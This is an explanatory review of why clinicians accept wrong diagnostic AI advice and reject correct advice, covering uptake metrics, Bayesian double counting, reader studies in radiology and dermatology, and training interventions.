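# Interventions to calibrate clinicians' reliance on accurate diagnostic AI

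## Why clinicians reject correct AI advice and accept wrong advice

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a patient's images, test results or history and produces a finding for a clinician to consider. The finding can be a flag, such as the outline a mammography program draws around suspicious tissue. It can also be a score, as when hospital software calculates the risk of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs and laboratory values and sends an alert if the score passes a threshold. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can read a written case and list the diagnoses that might explain it. Imaging dominates the market. *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026) reports that 1,039 of the roughly 1,300 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by December 2025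 were radiology tools.

With few exceptions, diagnostic AI advises and a clinician makes the final decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one exception, a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist looking at the images. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats a computer-generated list of diagnoses as a draft that supports clinical reasoning and that the professional should "review, revise and finalise". The accuracy of the final diagnosis therefore depends on how the clinician uses the advice, and clinicians can err by rejecting correct advice or accepting wrong advice.

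*Underreliance* means keeping one's own wrong judgement when the AI's advice is correct. For example, a physician settles on pneumonia and dismisses the model's correct suggestion of a blood clot in the lung. *Overreliance* means following wrong AI advice, as when a radiologist who would have called a mammogram benign sends a healthy woman for a biopsy because the program rated the image suspicious. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, and it produces overreliance. It can also lead a reader to skim an X-ray that the program left unmarked and miss a fracture. The FDA calls this an error of omission, and following incorrect advice an error of commission.

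The interventions discussed below aim for *calibrated reliance*, which means giving AI advice the weight its accuracy warrants, so that the clinician takes correct advice and rejects wrong advice. For example, a dermatologist with calibrated reliance accepts the program's correction when she has mistaken a melanoma for a mole, but overrules the program when it flags a smudge of ink.

How often clinicians agree with AI is a poor guide to why they accept or reject its advice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary-care visits in which clinicians could see the AI's list of diagnoses while deciding. They picked a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and its top entry in 60.9%. These percentages could come from careful physicians using a good model or from hurried ones who accepted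 what was on the screen.

### Physicians who had a stronger model to hand

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial from the end of 2023, is the best-known evidence of lost benefit. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also consult GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. For each case, the physicians wrote three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps they would take. Graders scored the answers against a rubric without knowing which group each answer came from.

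The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. All 22 physicians whose chat logs survived had used the tool, so the small difference was not simply due to physicians leaving it unopened.

The trial cannot establish whether physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. It did not record what they thought before consulting the model, so we cannot count the cases in which a physician kept a wrong first judgement despite correct advice. The physicians also wrote their own prompts, without training, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt that produced the model's 92% score. Goh and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the physicians' lower scores, and if they are right, some physicians never received the good advice. The rubric also matters,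 because it gave points for complete written reasoning as well as for the diagnosis, and a language model can write at length without tiring. Sánchez lists anchoring on a first impression and dismissal of contrary suggestions among the candidate explanations, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model, o1-preview, on the same six cases. It scored 97% and GPT-4 scored 92%, but six cases are too few to tell whether one model is better. The difference was much larger on five cases about what to do next for a patient, where o1-preview scored 89%, GPT-4 42%, and physicians with GPT-4 41%.

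Brodeur and colleagues tested the model o1 not only on prepared cases but also on the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. With only the information available at triage, o1 named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6% and the better physician at 78.9%. The comparison used text only. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, added that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, which differs from managing patients in real time.

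Newer systems have since replaced those models. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) gave the system's score in the simulation as 83%. Patients lose more from a physician's rejection of AI advice as the models improve.

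### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured radiologists' tendency to accept wrong AI advice. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating that helps doctors decide what happens next, from routine screening to biopsy. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers grounds to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

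| Experience of the reader | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the radiological society that published the study. They still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, an error that can lead to needless tests for a healthy woman.

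Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that carried correct suggestions with mammograms that carried wrong ones, but the readers did not first read the images unaided. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy as well as wrong ones lowering it, so the whole drop can't be attributed to wrong advice. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readers' answers did not affect any patient's care. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often they would follow it in the clinic.

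In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The AI's error was to leave these cancers unmarked, which is not wrong advice in the usual sense.

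Some of these errors reflect how clinicians respond to advice in general, whether it comes from AI or a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. According to the FDA, time pressure makes the problem worse because a clinician who must act at once cannot weigh other information.

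### Why a clinician discounts good advice

It is odd that clinicians readily accept wrong AI advice but also reject correct advice. Several explanations are plausible, some with stronger evidence than others.

The most obvious reason clinicians reject correct AI advice is confidence in their own reading. They know the reasons for their own diagnosis but usually cannot see how the model reached its diagnosis. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. Seniority seems to strengthen this tendency. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) describes a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with known answers. Clinicians recorded a diagnosis from an image of the ear and then saw the AI's. The two diagnoses differed in 499 assessments.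 Professors of otology switched to the AI's answer in 65.8% of their disagreements, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents.

Across all three groups, clinicians who rejected the AI's answer reached the correct diagnosis in only 33 of 104 cases; professors did so in 11 of 26. The other 71 rejections may not all have been underreliance, since the AI may also have been wrong in some of them. But although the professors were more willing to overrule the AI, they could not reliably tell when they should.

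Clinicians also reject correct advice because they remember false alarms. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that was already running in hundreds of US hospitals when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations. They found that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff who learn to dismiss such alerts are responding sensibly to experience. But clinicians can also learn to dismiss alerts from a much better program when the disease is rare. Suppose that 6 of 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, and that a program flags 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of the healthy women. It will flag about 5 women with cancer and about 99 without. A radiologist who works through those flags will find nearly all of them mistaken, and may take the next one less seriously.

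Clinicians also answer for the reports they sign. Sánchez explains that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. The first risk probably worries clinicians more for now, because adoption is so uneven that failing to use AI does not yet count as negligence. That would push them towards their own judgement. Dratsch, quoted in the RSNA release, recommends protecting against automation bias by making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the same pressure could plausibly make them more likely to reject correct advice.

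Sánchez also proposes that differences in how hard advice is to check explain both errors. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but a physician checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose by a language model has to redo much of the reasoning. Clinicians who can't spare the time or effort to check must rely on a general trust or distrust of the AI, and either will sometimes be wrong. No study in the review tested this explanation directly, but it would fit the findings that AI support raised detection in randomised trials of mammography and colonoscopy and did little for the physicians with GPT-4.

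### The interventions and the difficulty they share

Researchers have tried to correct these errors in five main ways. Training courses and short tutorials teach clinicians how a model works and where it tends to fail. Track-record disclosure tells them how accurate the model has been on past cases, for instance its sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Performance feedback shows them how their own past decisions and the AI's turned out. Commit-first reading makes clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the AI's output, whereas AI-first reading shows them the output from the start or while they are still deciding. Required checks make clinicians do something, such as compare the advice with the evidence, before accepting or rejecting it.

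An intervention can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other. Suppose a clinician and a model disagree in 100 cases, with the model right in 80 and the clinician right in 20. If she takes the model's answer half the time, without being able to tell when it is right, she refuses correct advice 40 times and follows wrong advice 10 times. If a course on automation bias leads her to take the model's answer only 30% of the time, she follows wrong advice 6 times but refuses correct advice 56 times. If she instead learns how accurate the model is and takes its answer 90% of the time, she refuses correct advice 8 times and follows wrong advice 18 times. Her accuracy on these cases rises from 50% to 74%, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. To reduce both errors at once, she would need some indication in each case of whether the model is right.

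## How calibrated reliance is defined and measured

Two rates measure whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. *Correct-advice uptake* (*a*) is the share of cases in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right. *Wrong-advice uptake* (*b*) is the same share for cases where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong. With perfectly calibrated reliance, *a* would be 1 and *b* would be 0. If the rates are equal, the clinician takes wrong advice as readily as correct advice. This happens when a clinician always ignores the AI (both rates are 0) or always follows it (both are 1).

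Many studies report these quantities under other names. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from earlier work, "relative AI reliance" for *a* and "relative self-reliance" for 1 − *b*.

### From uptake to accuracy

Suppose that a clinician and an AI separately answer yes or no on the same large set of cases, and that both are right in 68% of cases, only the AI in 17%, only the clinician in 7%, and neither in 8%. The clinician's unaided accuracy is therefore 75% (68 + 7), and the AI's accuracy is 85% (68 + 17).

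When there are only two possible answers, a clinician and an AI that are both right must have given the same answer, and so must a pair that are both wrong. The advice gives her no reason to change her mind in those cases. Her accuracy can change only in the other 24%, where she and the AI disagree. She gains a case whenever she gives up a wrong judgement for correct advice, and loses one whenever she gives up a right judgement for wrong advice:

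change in accuracy = *a* × (share of cases where only the AI is right) − *b* × (share of cases where only the clinician is right)

If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2, she gains 0.4 × 17 = 6.8 percentage points and loses 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so her accuracy rises from 75% to 80.4%. The table compares her with clinicians who make the same initial judgements but use the advice differently.

| How the clinician uses the advice | *a* | *b* | Points gained | Points lost | Final accuracy |
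|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75.0% |
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| More willing to follow it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 2.8 | 82.4% |
| Better at judging it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.7 | 82.8% |
| Always follows it | 1 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 85.0% |
| Follows it only when it is right | 1 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 92.0% |

Both rates are 0.2 higher for the more willing clinician. She gains 2 points without getting better at telling when the AI is right, because the AI is right in 17 of every 24 disagreements. She would gain even more by always accepting the AI's answer.

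The clinician who got better at judging the advice ends up with almost the same accuracy, 82.8%. Reporting only accuracy would hide the difference between her and the more willing clinician, which would matter if the AI got worse. If both moved to a hospital whose scanners the AI handles badly, there might be 7% of cases where only the AI is right and 17% where only the clinician is. The more willing clinician would then lose 2.6 percentage points of accuracy by using the AI, while the more discerning one would still gain 1.8. Studies therefore have to report *a* and *b* separately, and ideally for patients with and without the disease, since accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors.

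The formula is only approximate when there are more than two possible diagnoses. A clinician who was right at first might then switch to a diagnosis that neither she nor the AI had initially proposed, and *b* would not include that error.

### Why the first judgement has to be on record

Neither rate can be calculated unless the clinician records a judgement before seeing the advice. Von Felten and colleagues point out that if her first judgement matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. Without a recorded first judgement, the same is true of every case in which her final answer matches the advice.

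The resulting error can be large. In the invented example, the AI is wrong in 15 of every 100 cases, and the clinician at the starting point is also wrong in 9.4 of those 15. She would have been wrong in 8 of them anyway, and the AI misled her in the other 1.4. A researcher who saw only her final answers would find that they matched the AI's wrong advice 63% of the time, although her wrong-advice uptake is 20%. They would also match 88% of the AI's correct advice, although her correct-advice uptake is only 40%. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues likewise gives no value for *b*, because the radiologists saw a suggested category from the start.

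Researchers have no standard measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice. Ten compared only the person's final answer with the advice, and another ten used the equivalents of *a* and *b*. The other two used a finer classification that also covers cases where the person and the AI initially agreed. In 20 of the 22 experiments, most or all participants were not experts in the task, so the review offers little evidence about clinicians.

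A clinician who judges a case before and after seeing the AI's advice may change her mind because of the second look, and researchers will then attribute the change to the AI. To account for this, they can have a comparison group look twice without advice, or leave weeks between the two readings so that clinicians forget the case.

When the AI is accurate, *b* is hard to measure because it depends on cases where the AI is wrong and the clinician is right. At the rates in the invented example, a reader will see only three or four such cases in 50. Many experimenters therefore add extra errors to the AI's advice. This makes the estimate of *b* more precise, but it also makes the AI unusually unreliable, so readers may become warier than they would be in the clinic.

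### What 223 dermatologists did

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) recorded everything needed to calculate both rates. The researchers recruited 223 dermatologists in Germany, with 15 years of experience on average, to judge sets of images of 24 skin lesions. For each lesion, the dermatologists placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", then saw where an AI had supposedly placed it and could change their answer. The researchers had simulated the AI and made it wrong on five lesions, chosen at random. The dermatologists knew from the start that it was about 80% accurate.

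| | Answers | Share of all 5,352 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 2,853 | 53.3% |
| Only the AI right | 1,384 | 25.9% |
| Only the dermatologist right | 569 | 10.6% |
| Both wrong at first | 546 | 10.2% |

The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where only the AI was right, so *a* is 10.0%. They gave up a right answer in 82 of the 569 cases where only the dermatologist was right, so *b* is 14.4%. The formula predicts a gain of 0.100 × 25.9 − 0.144 × 10.6, or about 1.1 points. Their accuracy rose by 1.0 point, from 63.9% to 64.9%. The difference comes from nine answers that changed between right and wrong even though the dermatologist and the AI had agreed.

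If the dermatologists had adopted every AI answer, they would have been right 79% of the time. They lost most of the possible benefit through underreliance, since they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times and abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice only 82 times.

On these figures, the dermatologists were slightly more likely to follow wrong advice than correct advice. But Küper and colleagues also measured how far each slider moved towards the AI's position, and by that measure the dermatologists gave correct advice a little more weight. The measures differ partly because slider movement includes cases where the dermatologist already agreed with the AI and only became more certain. The scoring also affects the first measure, because the researchers counted any answer in the middle of the scale, from 41 to 60, as wrong. A dermatologist who had rightly put a malignant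 lesion at 62 could move to 58 and count as misled, while one who had put it at 35 had to move 26 points to count as corrected. The study is good evidence that the dermatologists seldom changed their minds, but weak evidence about whether they could tell correct advice from wrong.

The questionnaires in the same study show that a single influence can change both rates together. Dermatologists who were generally more inclined to trust technology trusted this system more, and through that trust they took more correct advice and more wrong advice. Those with more years in practice took less of both, and neither trait made dermatologists better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

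Dermatologists in the experiment worked without the patient history and skin examination they normally use, and the AI gave no reasons for its answers. The researchers chose which lesions the AI would get wrong without regard to difficulty, so some of its errors may have been on lesions that a real program would have classified easily.

### The best use of advice in a single case

Under the definitions so far, a clinician overrelies on AI whenever she follows wrong advice, whatever she could have known when she decided. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging her by the outcome. If all the evidence in a case makes the AI 90% likely to be right, a clinician who follows it has decided well, even if it turns out to be wrong.

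One proposed measure compares a clinician with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same evidence and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. The clinician loses accuracy relative to this ideal by accepting the AI's answer in too many or too few disagreements, and loses more by accepting it in the wrong ones.

In the invented example, the clinician initially sides with the AI in 34% of disagreements, and her accuracy is 80.4%. A perfect reader, assumed to be able to tell from the evidence in each case who is right, would reach 92%. If the clinician followed the AI equally often but only when it was right, her accuracy would be 83.2%, so she loses 2.8 points by following it in the wrong cases and the other 8.8 by following it too seldom. If she adds 0.2 to both her rate of following the AI when it is right and her rate when it is wrong, the loss from following it too seldom falls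 to 4 points, but the loss from following it in the wrong cases doubles to 5.6. Her overall accuracy still rises to 82.4%.

The two losses may need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who misjudges the AI's overall accuracy may need to see its past accuracy. Someone who knows that figure but still sides with the AI in the wrong cases may need an incentive to think harder, a procedure that requires it, or a better display of the evidence.

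### Combining two opinions without counting evidence twice

The ideal decision-maker combines evidence by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. A 10% probability of disease means odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable that evidence is in a patient with the disease as in one without it. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the *log-odds*.

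Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which raises the odds to 1:1, a 50% chance. An AI then reports a result that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia. If its evidence were independent of hers, the odds would rise to 4:1, an 80% chance.

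But the AI looked at the same X-ray and may have responded to the same shadow that the radiologist has already counted. Among patients whose X-rays look to her like this one, she needs to know how much more common the AI's result is in those with pneumonia than in those without it. If it is 1.5 times as common, the correct odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. By treating the two opinions as independent, she has counted part of the evidence twice and become far too confident.

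Double counting can even move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have some abnormality, and that for one patient the radiologist estimates a 60% chance and the AI estimates 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the abnormality, because it is twice the usual rate. If she treats it as independent of her own reading, she raises her estimate to 78%. But the AI's estimate comes from the same X-ray and is lower than hers, which is often a reason to lower her estimate.

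### Radiologists who were given an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 professional radiologists with this benchmark. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they estimated the probability of several abnormalities and said whether each needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

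Every radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it used only the image.

The researchers ran the experiment in three ways because each had a weakness that another could cover:

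- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw a patient twice. Memory could not affect the results, but the researchers could not compare one radiologist's readings of the same patient with and without AI.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. They could not have remembered the AI's answer at the first reading, but the second look might itself have changed their answers.

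The radiologists first received an unusually thorough introduction to the AI. They learned how its developers had built it and how accurate it was on different findings, saw its output on 50 example patients, and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% of respondents thought the AI was inaccurate.

The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York as the correct answer, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the study. Its area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the abnormality than to one without, was 0.85. The best statistical combination of the AI's probability with a radiologist's own reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

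When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance between their estimates and the correct answer by 4%.

The average was unchanged because gains and losses of similar size offset each other. The radiologists did better with AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but harmed the performance of those who had been confident, and usually right, that no abnormality was present. With AI, 48% of the radiologists improved. A Bayesian reader who understood how the AI worked would never expect to lose accuracy from extra information, so the losses suggest that the radiologists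 made some error in combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment.

To identify the error, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the log-odds sum with a weight on each part:

radiologist's final log-odds = (weight on the AI) × (log of the AI's likelihood ratio) + (weight on own evidence) × (log-odds before seeing the AI)

An ideal reader would give the AI and their own evidence a weight of 1 each, and would adjust the AI's likelihood ratio for what they already know. The best-fitting version of the model gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and the radiologists' own evidence a weight of 0.88, and assumed that the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Versions that assumed they allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

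The radiologists seem to have given the AI too little weight and also ignored the fact that it had read the same image. Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice but can't explain the losses, because a radiologist who adjusts her estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth than if she had not adjusted it. Ignoring the shared image can cause losses, because it can make her adjust too far or in the wrong direction.

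The data fit this explanation fairly well. In 25% of readings, the theory predicted that a radiologist who ignored the overlap would still benefit from the AI, and the average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 23%, it predicted that she would move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the remaining 52%, it made no firm prediction, and the error rose by 0.032, so the changes almost cancel out across all readings.

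The evidence for double counting is less direct than the evidence that accuracy did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues could not observe what each radiologist saw in an X-ray, so they inferred it from the probabilities she gave without the AI. The estimated weight on the AI also depends on the model. It was 0.53 in the version that allowed fully for the overlap, about twice the other estimate. Both estimates are well below 1, so the radiologists underweighted the AI in either case.

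Whether the AI outperforms most radiologists also depends on the standard of correctness. When the researchers scored answers against the average opinion of the other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% of the radiologists. The effects of showing radiologists the AI's output followed the same pattern with this scoring.

### Why better AI may not fix the problem

Double counting does more harm when the AI and the clinician draw on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this theoretically for a clinician who treats the AI's evidence as wholly independent of her own. It models the effect of AI help as the value of what the AI adds to her knowledge, minus the harm from misusing it.

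If the overlap is small, as when an AI analyses blood tests that the clinician has not read, even a weak AI helps her. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, so she should see its advice only if it is accurate enough for the new information to outweigh the double counting. With a large overlap, she should not decide with the AI's help, however accurate it is. She should decide without it if it is weak and leave the decision to it if it is strong.

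In all three situations, once the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than with a clinician who keeps making the same mistake. Amin and colleagues conclude that clinicians can delay this by learning to use the advice better. This is a mathematical result about an idealised clinician, and it leaves out the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues found. But it gives reason to doubt that replacing an older model such as CheXpert with a better one would by itself make clinicians and AI work well together.

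### Giving each case to the clinician or the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's opinion with their own, a hospital might do better by not asking them to combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases among the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with AI. The AI would read every X-ray first, and the probability it gave would determine which of the three made the decision. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

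For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take over more of the cases in which the AI's prediction is uncertain, up to 51% of all cases. But they should read most of these without seeing the AI's output. Showing it to them is the best option in only a few cases, because when it improves their decisions, the AI alone usually does even better. The division of cases that minimised errors also saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time, compared with sending every patient to an unaided radiologist.

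If radiologists combined evidence correctly, most cases should instead go to a radiologist with AI when misses are seriously harmful. The conclusion that cases should go to either AI or a radiologist, but rarely to both, therefore holds only while radiologists keep making errors in combining evidence, which Agarwal and colleagues say training or experience might correct. They also considered one abnormality at a time and assumed that radiologists would read as before under the new system. A radiologist who knows that the AI has kept the easy cases may read the rest differently. It is unclear whether the result extends to generative AI, which can explain its output and answer questions.

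Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's authors, has since argued for a similar division of work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes an editorial he wrote with the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Radiology* in 2025. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," he says there. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest three ways to divide the work. The AI could prepare the case, for instance by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist could interpret the images. The radiologist could interpret the images first and leave the report and follow-up recommendations to the AI. Or a department could sort patients by difficulty, so that the AI clears normal X-rays alone and a radiologist reads the abnormal ones.

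Only the last of these closely resembles what Agarwal and colleagues analysed. In the other two, the AI takes over tasks around the diagnosis, so the radiologist no longer has to weigh a second opinion against her own. But a summary of the records can also be wrong or incomplete, so the radiologist must still decide whether to trust it. The editorial is a proposal, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

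The main objection is that clinicians have information that the AI lacks. *Beyond autonomy* (Bagci, 2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, argues that AI should work as a teammate because clinicians supply context, judgement in unusual cases, and accountability. The experiment supports the point about context, since the clinical history improved the radiologists' readings and their estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. This is a good reason not to give every case to the AI, but a weaker objection to dividing the cases, because radiologists would keep those in which the AI's prediction is uncertain and could use the history there. The danger is that nobody would consult the history in cases that the AI clears with high confidence. Developers could also train an AI on clinical histories, although Agarwal and colleagues note that privacy rules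 make such data hard to obtain.

Bagci also warns that dividing a task creates new points of failure. In a Stanford study that the commentary cites, a diagnostic system assembled from the best AI program for each step was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for one built from weaker programs that worked together better. Every part of that system was software, so the result is only suggestive about handovers between software and radiologists. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because the commentary accepts that AI can work alone on simple, low-risk, high-volume tasks, such as reporting normal chest X-rays.

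Legal responsibility is a more immediate obstacle. As long as a clinician is responsible for the diagnosis, a hospital can't simply hand the AI the cases in which it does better alone. The hospital can still withhold the AI's output when showing it would do harm, or try to teach clinicians to use the AI better.

Even where the law rules out using AI alone, any intervention must be compared with the AI's own accuracy. A course that raised the clinician in the invented example from 80.4% to 82.4% would look like a success, but she could have reached 85% by accepting every AI answer. To justify having her weigh the advice at all, an intervention has to take her past 85%, and past what the hospital could achieve by dividing the cases between her and the AI. To pass 85% in this example, she has to recognise at least some of the cases in which the AI is wrong, because following it more often is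 not enough.

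## Training courses and introductory tutorials

Training to help clinicians recognise an AI's mistakes can take several forms, with different aims. A course in general AI literacy explains how models learn from data, why they make errors and how to question their output. A tutorial introduces one system, including its strengths and typical errors, before clinicians start to use it. In practice sessions, clinicians work through cases with a system that gives some wrong advice, and find out afterwards which advice was wrong.

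A literacy course mainly changes what clinicians expect from AI in general. Those who thought models were infallible should become warier, and those who dismissed them should become more willing to consider their advice, but the course does little to help them judge a particular scan. A tutorial on a specific program can help with that. If a clinician learns that the program often mistakes blood vessels for tumours, she has a reason to reject a mark on a vessel and accept one elsewhere, so her correct-advice uptake could rise while her wrong-advice uptake falls. Practice on cases the program gets wrong can also change her habits, because a clinician who has only been told that a program misses fractures may still skim the X-rays it leaves unmarked until she misses a fracture herself.

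### Courses in AI literacy

Most courses are short. *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 articles on AI teaching in US medical education and found mostly isolated workshops, lectures and electives, often for radiologists or eye doctors. One typical example, a three-day course for radiology residents, raised their confidence and self-reported knowledge. The courses mainly teach facts and skills, with less on automation bias and how far a clinician should trust a given output.

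McGrath and colleagues propose a curriculum, running from medical school into practice, that would teach clinicians to assess AI output as they would a junior colleague's work. It would also correct outdated scepticism, such as the belief that language models merely repeat probable words, which could lead a physician to dismiss good advice. The review describes what courses teach but does not measure whether they work. Higher confidence would not show that they do, since a clinician can feel well prepared and still accept wrong advice.

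Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, gave 326 general practitioners and internists a test, a 90-minute online course and then a similar test. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%. But the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test, and there was no control group, so the study cannot separate the effect of the course from the effect of GPT-4, which may account for the whole rise. The participants were probably unusually motivated, because only a fifth of the eligible physicians who had signed up completed the study.

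The course told physicians to examine the AI's reasoning before accepting an answer. Afterwards, they were more confident in the AI's accuracy and more willing to use it with patients. These are changes in general attitude, and the test scores do not show whether the physicians also rejected the AI's wrong answers.

### Trained physicians in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran two randomised trials with physicians who had all completed a much longer course. Its 20 hours of training included how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

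The trial in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 licensed physicians, of whom 58 finished. They had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. One group could use OpenAI's GPT-4o and conventional resources, and the other could use only conventional resources. Graders scored the candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

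In the trial by Goh and colleagues, US physicians gained only 2 points from GPT-4, which scored 92% alone. They closed about a ninth of the gap between unaided physicians and the model, while the physicians in Pakistan closed about 70% of theirs. The US physicians had not received the training, which may explain some of the difference, but the trials also used different models and the physicians started from very different levels. Those in Pakistan scored 43% unaided, compared with 74% for those in the US, so they had more to gain from the model and perhaps less reason to defend their own diagnoses.

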